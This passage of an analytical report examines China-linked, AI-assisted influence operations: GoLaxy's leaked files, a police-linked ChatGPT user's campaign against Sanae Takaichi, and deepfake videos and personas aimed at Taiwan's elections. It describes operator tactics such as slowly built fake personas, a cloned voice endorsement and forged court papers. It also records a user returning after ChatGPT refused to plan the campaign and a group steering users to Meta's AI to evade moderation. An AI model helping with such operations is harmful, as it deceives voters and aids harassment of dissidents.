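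Vendors' figures can be greatly inflated. In recordings that circulated in October 2025, the alleged manager of an unnamed Beijing data company tells a military researcher that its Facebook accounts in Taiwan are growing from 5.8 million to 60 million. The Taipei Times report relies on an anonymous Taiwanese official for the speakers' identities. If the translation is right, the manager was claiming more than twice as many accounts as Taiwan has people.

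Most of the GoLaxy documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work came more than two years before ChatGPT, and older machine learning could already rank accounts by influence, so that work is not evidence of what generative AI can do. During China's COVID lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts, much like a Russian troll farm's, to promote Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, apparently to little effect. The 2023 weekly report shows monitoring and analysis.

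Several accounts associate GoLaxy's personas with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The New York Times found DeepSeek on GoLaxy's website, as part of its public platform, and Goldstein told Thomson, a reporter for The Register, that some of the documents also refer to it. DeepSeek's R1 version came out in January 2025, three months before Goldstein received the files, so it cannot have played any part in the campaigns in Hong Kong in 2020 or around Taiwan's election in January 2024. The essay describes the modern system before the two campaigns, so a reader could easily suppose that the system had carried them out.

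Accounts differ on which members of the US Congress GoLaxy profiled, and on whether 117 is the number of members or the number of the Congress. Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy had profiles of "at least 117 members". Defense One called them sitting lawmakers, The New York Times called them current and former members, and The Record called them Republicans. But The Online Citizen, following Doublethink Lab, describes data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023. In June 2026, an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) wrote instead that the data covered all sitting members.

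The number 117 probably refers to the 117th Congress rather than a count of legislators. It would be a strange coincidence for a company to profile exactly 117 legislators in those years, and a list from that Congress would include people who had left office by 2025. The main evidence against this reading is that every representative named in the documents is a Republican, although The New York Times thought it likely that GoLaxy had collected data on Democrats too. A list of the whole Congress would be longer, at more than 500 people, but less sinister, because anyone can download a list of its members. The documents do not show how detailed the profiles are.

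### GoLaxy's denials

GoLaxy told The New York Times that it was not creating a bot network or psychological profiling tools and had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on American officials. It described itself as "a purely independent commercial enterprise" with no affiliation to any government body.

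GoLaxy's ownership, leadership and customers contradict its claim of independence. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), a chart of the company's connections, lists the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology among GoLaxy's owners and the party's internet offices in Qinghai and Tibet among its customers. Ohlberg points out that GoLaxy's chairman is also the institute's deputy director. The client list in the leaked files also names China's internet regulator, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office and the military's Base 311. These ties don't prove that Chinese officials direct the company's daily work, and American officials acknowledge that they may not.

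The remaining denials are harder to judge. After the newspaper asked for comment, GoLaxy began deleting references to its government work from its website, which suggests that it wanted to hide its clients but is only weak evidence that GoPro works. Two of GoLaxy's partners were already under American trade restrictions, so its managers had reason to fear them too. They would probably have issued the same denial whether the system had run a campaign or had only appeared in a sales pitch.

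### One firm in a crowded market

Ohlberg used the same documents, along with company websites and procurement records, and reached a less dramatic conclusion than Goldstein and Benson. In Ohlberg's account, GoLaxy is a fairly typical company in a large industry that exists mainly because Chinese officials fear criticism at home. An online outcry counts as a failure of government and can damage officials' careers. A 2016 central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents, and courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now routinely buy software that warns them of one. GoLaxy was already selling such a system in 2009, using a contaminated milk powder scandal as its example.

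No single supplier dominates the market. GoLaxy competes with listed companies, offshoots of state media and other spin-offs from the Academy, so it has a commercial motive to promise more than it can deliver. Domestic worries explain some of the interest in foreign platforms. Even officials in minor cities want software that covers Western social media and controls thousands of fake accounts, because a scandal about their city can start abroad. These officials may not care much whether the accounts persuade foreigners.

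The products are also less automatic than their advertising implies. One company's "smart" commenting system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Full automation was still mostly in testing, and the fake accounts that researchers had identified in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Doublethink Lab attributes four accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, partly because the company's engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

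GoLaxy's staff complain in the same files about limited funding and the difficulty of building fake personas on Facebook. Platforms have become good enough at detecting mass automation that the company has turned to accounts that each imitate one ordinary user. The "new era" argument is weakest here, because a language model takes most of the work out of writing but does not remove the work of maintaining convincing accounts, which grows with every account added. The complaints are more believable than the company's boasts, since it has little reason to invent failures.

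Automation may have advanced since Ohlberg wrote in April 2026. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that groups linked to China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with limited human input, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Goldstein and Benson were therefore right that these operations were becoming more automated. The individual tailoring central to their argument has less support. Vanderbilt's own study of Taiwan in late 2026 did not establish that it was happening, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

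### The police-linked ChatGPT user

The user whom OpenAI banned had no product to sell and mostly asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", presumably for superiors. One report put 300 operators in the user's province, and others referred to equivalent teams elsewhere. The reports mentioned thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and more than 100 tactics. Some tactics went well beyond social media. Operators had supposedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and had sent a platform documents forged to look as if they came from an American county court.

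The user described AI as a tool for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. Teams in the province had reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If so, OpenAI saw only a limited part of the operation, because a model running on an operator's own machine leaves no record with an American company.

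In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan had six elements:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi;
- send politicians complaints about her stance on immigration from fake foreign residents;
- stir up anger over the cost of living;
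- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- direct public anger at American tariffs and away from China;
- spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, which delayed the operators by two weeks at most. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked for help wording a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, now without the Inner Mongolia element.

The report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", a phrase rare enough for investigators to search for. They found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. A version in more idiomatic Japanese appeared in November, and one YouTube channel posted the same video under both hashtags. By 28 November, no video on that channel had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no engagement.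 One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user estimated that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so the surviving posts are only part of the effort.

Other claims matched public evidence. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America reported a wave of such posts in 2023. The user also mentioned a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. In 2024, OpenAI had linked a site with that name as its logo to Spamouflage. This match strengthens the connection Meta had earlier made between the network and the police.

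OpenAI gave the case no category on the Breakout Scale, although it placed the Russian network Rybar near the top of Category 3 in the same report. It judged that the campaign against Takaichi had achieved little. It was more cautious about the effect of the harassment of dissidents. The user said that some of them had lost followers, posted less or given up. Three of the main targets still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

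### Comparing the two sets of records

Both sets of records show organisation and ambition, but in both the evidence of success comes from the operators themselves. Anyone can read the GoLaxy archive, but it contains few traces of live operations that a researcher could follow up. The ChatGPT user's prompts included a hashtag, names and dates, though only OpenAI has seen the prompts in full. Investigators searched for these details online and confirmed that operators had carried out some of the work, but found almost no audience for the campaign against Takaichi. It would therefore be reasonable to trust GoLaxy's claims about what it built more than its claims about what it achieved.

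The records also come from different parts of the state. GoLaxy lists military, party and intelligence clients, while the ChatGPT user was linked to the police. Their shared interest in DeepSeek is not evidence of a joint programme, since many Chinese organisations use it. In both sets of records, the best-supported uses of AI are collecting posts, sorting people, translating and drafting. These uses save labour before anyone sees the result, but one province apparently still needed 300 operators.

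## What election monitoring shows: Taiwan in January 2024 and November 2026

Elections are a good time to look for influence operations because operators have to act before a known date, while Taiwanese officials and fact-checkers are watching alongside foreign companies and newspapers. Most of the evidence comes from the campaigns for the presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024 and the local elections of 28 November 2026.

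### The January 2024 election

In April 2024, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* described the AI content its analysts had seen before Taiwan's January election. Spamouflage had created material in two campaigns and amplified several other pieces. It did not make every fake it shared, since other operators linked to the Chinese Communist Party were also using AI by then.

The most deceptive item was a fake endorsement from Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, who had run for president as an independent and withdrawn in November 2023. On election day, Spamouflage published videos in which a voice that sounded like Gou's endorsed another candidate. Gou had endorsed nobody, and Microsoft judged that AI had probably generated the voice. YouTube acted against the videos before they reached many users.

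A fake letter from Gou backing the same candidate was already circulating. Taiwan's main fact-checking organisations debunked it, one of them as early as 1 January, and Gou's campaign disowned it and promised legal action. Microsoft does not say who wrote the letter. Voters who had heard that the letter was fake had some reason to doubt the recording too. Releasing a fake on election day limits the time fact-checkers have to respond, but also the time an account with few followers has to reach listeners.

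The avatar anchors were cheaper to make. Operators used CapCut, a video tool from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. One anchor claimed without evidence that William Lai, the DPP's presidential candidate, had fathered illegitimate children, the Taipei Times reported. In other videos, avatars read aloud from an e-book attacking Tsai Ing-wen, the outgoing president. Spamouflage had used avatar anchors since the Wolf News videos, and Microsoft saw it use more of them in the months around the election.

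In December 2023 Spamouflage also promoted a series of AI-generated memes that counted down the days left to remove the DPP from power. Some contained accusations that Lai had embezzled money from a national infrastructure programme. They used the mainland's simplified characters, so Taiwanese readers could probably guess where they came from. Microsoft says that Spamouflage "promoted" the memes, so it is less clear who made them than who made the Gou videos.

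Microsoft said its analysts had never before seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, though they may have missed an earlier case. It also concluded that the content had done little to sway audiences. That fits YouTube's quick response and Spamouflage's record elsewhere, but Microsoft gives no view counts for the memes or the anchors and describes no survey of voters. A companion post, Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, says such content is unlikely to affect election results but warns that further experiments may work better.

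### The National Security Bureau's count

The largest numbers before the 2026 local elections came from the National Security Bureau (NSB), Taiwan's main intelligence agency. In October it told legislators that China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information online in the first nine months of the year, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). That was about 48% more than the 1.69 million it had counted in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Says China-Linked False or Disputed Information Rose About 48%* (2026). The bureau also reported an average of 2.58 million cyberattacks a day on government agencies, which is a separate measure despite the similar number.

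The count is about 9,000 items a day. It is hard to interpret because it combines false items with "disputed" ones, which may be opinions or unresolved accusations. The total also depends on how much evidence the bureau requires before it ties an item to China. A 48% rise could mean that operators are producing more, perhaps because AI has made posts cheaper to produce, or that the bureau has become better at finding them. The count does not measure how many people read the items.

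Two days later, Seong's *대만 정보기관 '중국의 선거 개입 관련 사건 약 100건 파악'* (2026) reported a much smaller figure, saying the bureau had identified about 100 cases connected with Chinese election interference. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Warns of Suspected Election Interference Ahead of Nov. 28 Vote* (2026) reports that the bureau's director-general, Tsai Ming-yen, had just listed six suspected methods aimed at specific groups and audiences. At least one does not involve fake posts. The bureau alleges that China used discounted airfares to encourage Taiwanese living there to fly home and vote, according to webindia123's *China accused of six tactics to interfere in Taiwans local elections* (2026). A few thousand extra voters would matter more in a close county race than a large number of unread posts.

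### Content farms and Threads accounts in 2026

By 2026 some operators were using AI to avoid the mistake in the countdown memes. A team led by Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and RAND, found part of a prompt in an article on a Chinese content farm, a website that produces articles in bulk. The prompt asked for a version in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) explains that someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it stayed in the article's editing history. Jao considers the prompt better evidence of targeting of Taiwan than traditional characters alone, because people outside Taiwan also read those characters.

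Taiwanese security officials blamed Beijing for other content farms and Facebook pages, including one called WeTalk. The sites and pages republished articles from pro-China media and ran columns under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars who had not written them, according to SETN's *北京介選又出招* (2026).

Some networks operated without AI. In March 2026 Meta reported removing one that originated in China and criticised Taiwan's ruling party through several Facebook pages. Its operators used proxy servers to appear to be in Taiwan and spent about $15,000 on advertising, paid in Hong Kong, Chinese and Taiwanese currency. Jao thinks people coordinated the network by hand. Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reported that in June an expert suspected another coordinated Facebook campaign was a trial run for the November vote.

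The largest set of accounts was on Threads, a text-based Meta platform popular in Taiwan. Eight days before the vote, Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reported that officials had flagged nearly 2,700 accounts to the company. Almost all of them had been opened in the previous four months, apparently in batches. An internal government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 groups with similar Chinese names and different numbers. Of these 2,400, 74% gave their location as China, about 25% gave none and 1% gave Russia, according to *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯* (Tseng, 2026).

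Officials said some of these personas began as ordinary Taiwanese users who posted about fortune-telling. They later criticised the government, attacked candidates and announced they were too disappointed in the ruling party to vote. This resembles the patient method in the Chinese military's old guide to Facebook.

Meta removed the accounts but disputed their importance. According to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026), Meta said that its automated systems had already disabled many of them, that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' description. Meta may define an election post more narrowly, or the officials may have described a few active accounts in a mostly dormant batch. Meta can see data that the government cannot, but it also has an interest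 in presenting fake accounts on its platform as harmless. If Meta is right, this part of the campaign fits the old pattern of high volume and hardly any audience.

### Videos that found an audience

The AI videos drew much more engagement. A separate government report covered about 260 accounts that circulated more than 2,150 AI-generated videos and drew about 2.35 million comments and shares. That is an average of about 1,100 per video, far more than the police-linked unit in OpenAI's records usually got for a post. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians and policies. Some accused Puma Shen, the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, of having bullied fellow students, which Shen denied.

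BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news organisation, investigated what may be an overlapping set. According to Hung (2026), in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*, they found a China-linked network that had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP within a year. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. They had been viewed tens of millions of times since May 2025, with more than half of those views in the last four months before the election.

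Many of the videos were jokes that showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes, or Tsai doing popular dances. Others spread rumours, including one that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war. The presidential office called this completely untrue. The most widely shared video put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied the accusation and took legal action. Some videos flattered KMT candidates, including Ko Chih-en, who appeared in an invented classroom fight with Shen.

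The evidence for a Chinese connection is fairly good, though circumstantial. Some of the accounts had links to a Chinese company called Borderless, which the NSB had previously accused of operations against Taiwan. Many supposedly Taiwanese accounts mixed simplified characters into their posts and showed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. The accounts also posted mostly during office hours, which suggests paid staff but doesn't show which side of the strait they worked on, because Taiwan and mainland China share a time zone.

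After the vote, Doublethink Lab, which had analysed the GoLaxy documents, reported on another set of suspected China-linked Threads accounts. The accounts had published thousands of posts about the elections, mostly critical of the DPP, and posts from 100 of them had attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That is an average of more than 250,000 views for each of the 100, although the other accounts may have drawn far fewer.

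These cases are exceptions to the pattern of low engagement, at least in views. The noxparable videos must have averaged tens of thousands of views, compared with a few hundred at most for the Wolf News videos. AI also contributed more than it had to the Harlan Report's hit, because showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform required a fake image. The totals do not show how much of the engagement was authentic, but a large real audience is plausible because short videos mocking famous politicians are easy to enjoy and share.

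Taiwan's law on election deepfakes seems to have played no part in the response. Under rules passed in May 2023, a candidate can ask the police to examine a suspect recording. If they confirm that it is a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, and platforms must comply within two days or face a fine. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, points out that nobody had reported an election deepfake through this procedure in more than three years, and blames the safeguards that legislators added to protect free speech. The procedure would also have been too slow to help against the Gou recording, a fake released on election day.

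### Vanderbilt's research on AI personas

Four days before the local elections, *The New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found AI-assisted personas trying to influence the vote. According to the Portuguese version of the article, *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026), the accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities, some with sexually suggestive pictures, before moving on to political messages.

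The researchers worked with Doublethink Lab and studied accounts active in October and November. They used a tool developed at Vanderbilt that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to tell human accounts from automated ones. It detected three types of inauthentic activity: traditional, AI-powered and mixed. The researchers called some of the mixed accounts "cyberborgs" because they combined AI-generated images with content from human operators.

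Some accounts spent months publishing provocative AI images on Instagram, then began posting about politics on Threads as the vote approached. Others accused the DPP of corruption and incompetence. A subtler group posed as supporters of the DPP government while interacting with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's message. Brett Benson, who had helped analyse the GoLaxy files, stressed the patience involved in building such identities before using them.

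The study shows a change in method, but not that the method worked. Webindia123's summary gives neither the number of accounts nor any engagement figures, so the research cannot be counted as a break with the earlier record. GoLaxy's documents prompted the project, but the summary does not attribute the accounts to the company. The detection method, which looks for machine-like language, will probably miss the best AI writing and may flag real people who let a chatbot polish their posts.

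### Disputes over the sources

Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in Taiwanese politics. The NSB answers to a DPP government, and the officials who spoke to Reuters described attacks on that government just before a vote. Shen once chaired Doublethink Lab, which took part in the Vanderbilt study and produced the figure of 25 million views. A KMT voter could reasonably want someone else to check the Lab's data, though Shen's past role does not make it wrong.

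The KMT contests such charges, and Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwan's elections. Accusations of paid posting are also made against the other side. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) notes that in mid-October one Taiwanese politician insinuated that people supporting Shen online were paid propagandists.

Evidence from outside Taiwan's government and the Lab is therefore especially useful. Microsoft's report on 2024, Meta's removal in March and the BBC's work with The Reporter support the general claim that China-linked operators target Taiwanese politics, usually the DPP, but they cannot confirm the NSB's total or the Lab's view count.

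Some attacks may have been domestic. In December Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation, published a study of the election with the German Institute Taipei. It described an anonymous website called Blue Sky 1010 that attacked Shen and released up to 90% of its allegations in the 72 hours before the vote. A group of 641 coordinated accounts posted little but commented heavily on other people's posts. They also encouraged users to ask Meta's AI assistant questions, apparently to get around moderation.

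SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026) reports that the researchers considered the operation highly localised. Either Taiwanese partisans or outsiders who knew the island well could have run it.

### Effects on voters and on trust

On 28 November, the DPP won 10 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties but lost Taipei, where its candidate was Shen, the videos' most prominent local target. Shen would probably have lost without the videos, because the DPP has not won the Taipei mayoralty since 1994. The 2024 results were just as ambiguous, since Lai won the presidency despite the memes but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature. Nobody can observe either election without the operation, and voters throughout Taiwan could see the posts, so no city or county can serve as a comparison.

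Experiments and surveys could help measure how the videos affect voters, which the monitors' counts of posts, accounts and views cannot do. Researchers could show the drug video to a random half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone about Shen a week later. This would measure the video's effect on people who watch it, but not how many would have watched it to the end on their own phones. Researchers could also interview the same voters before and after a campaign and ask what they had seen. But people who see many anti-DPP videos probably disliked the party already, so a simple comparison with other voters would exaggerate the effect.

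Some experts think votes are the wrong thing to measure. Chew reports their view that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even when it does not directly influence how people vote. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that such operations need not promote any candidate, and that they amplify conflict until people hate one another, grow disgusted with democratic politics and do not vote. This would explain the personas who announced that they would not vote, and perhaps those who posed as DPP supporters, since an operator who wants to stir up conflict can use both sides.

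The argument is plausible but difficult to test. Trust and turnout fall for many domestic reasons, and people who blame China can always claim an effect on trust when they find none on votes. Regularly polling the same people on how much they trust the vote count, the press and their opponents would at least show whether trust had fallen most among those who saw the posts. An official warning about 2.5 million false or disputed items a few weeks before a vote may also give people reason to doubt what they read, even if the figure is accurate.
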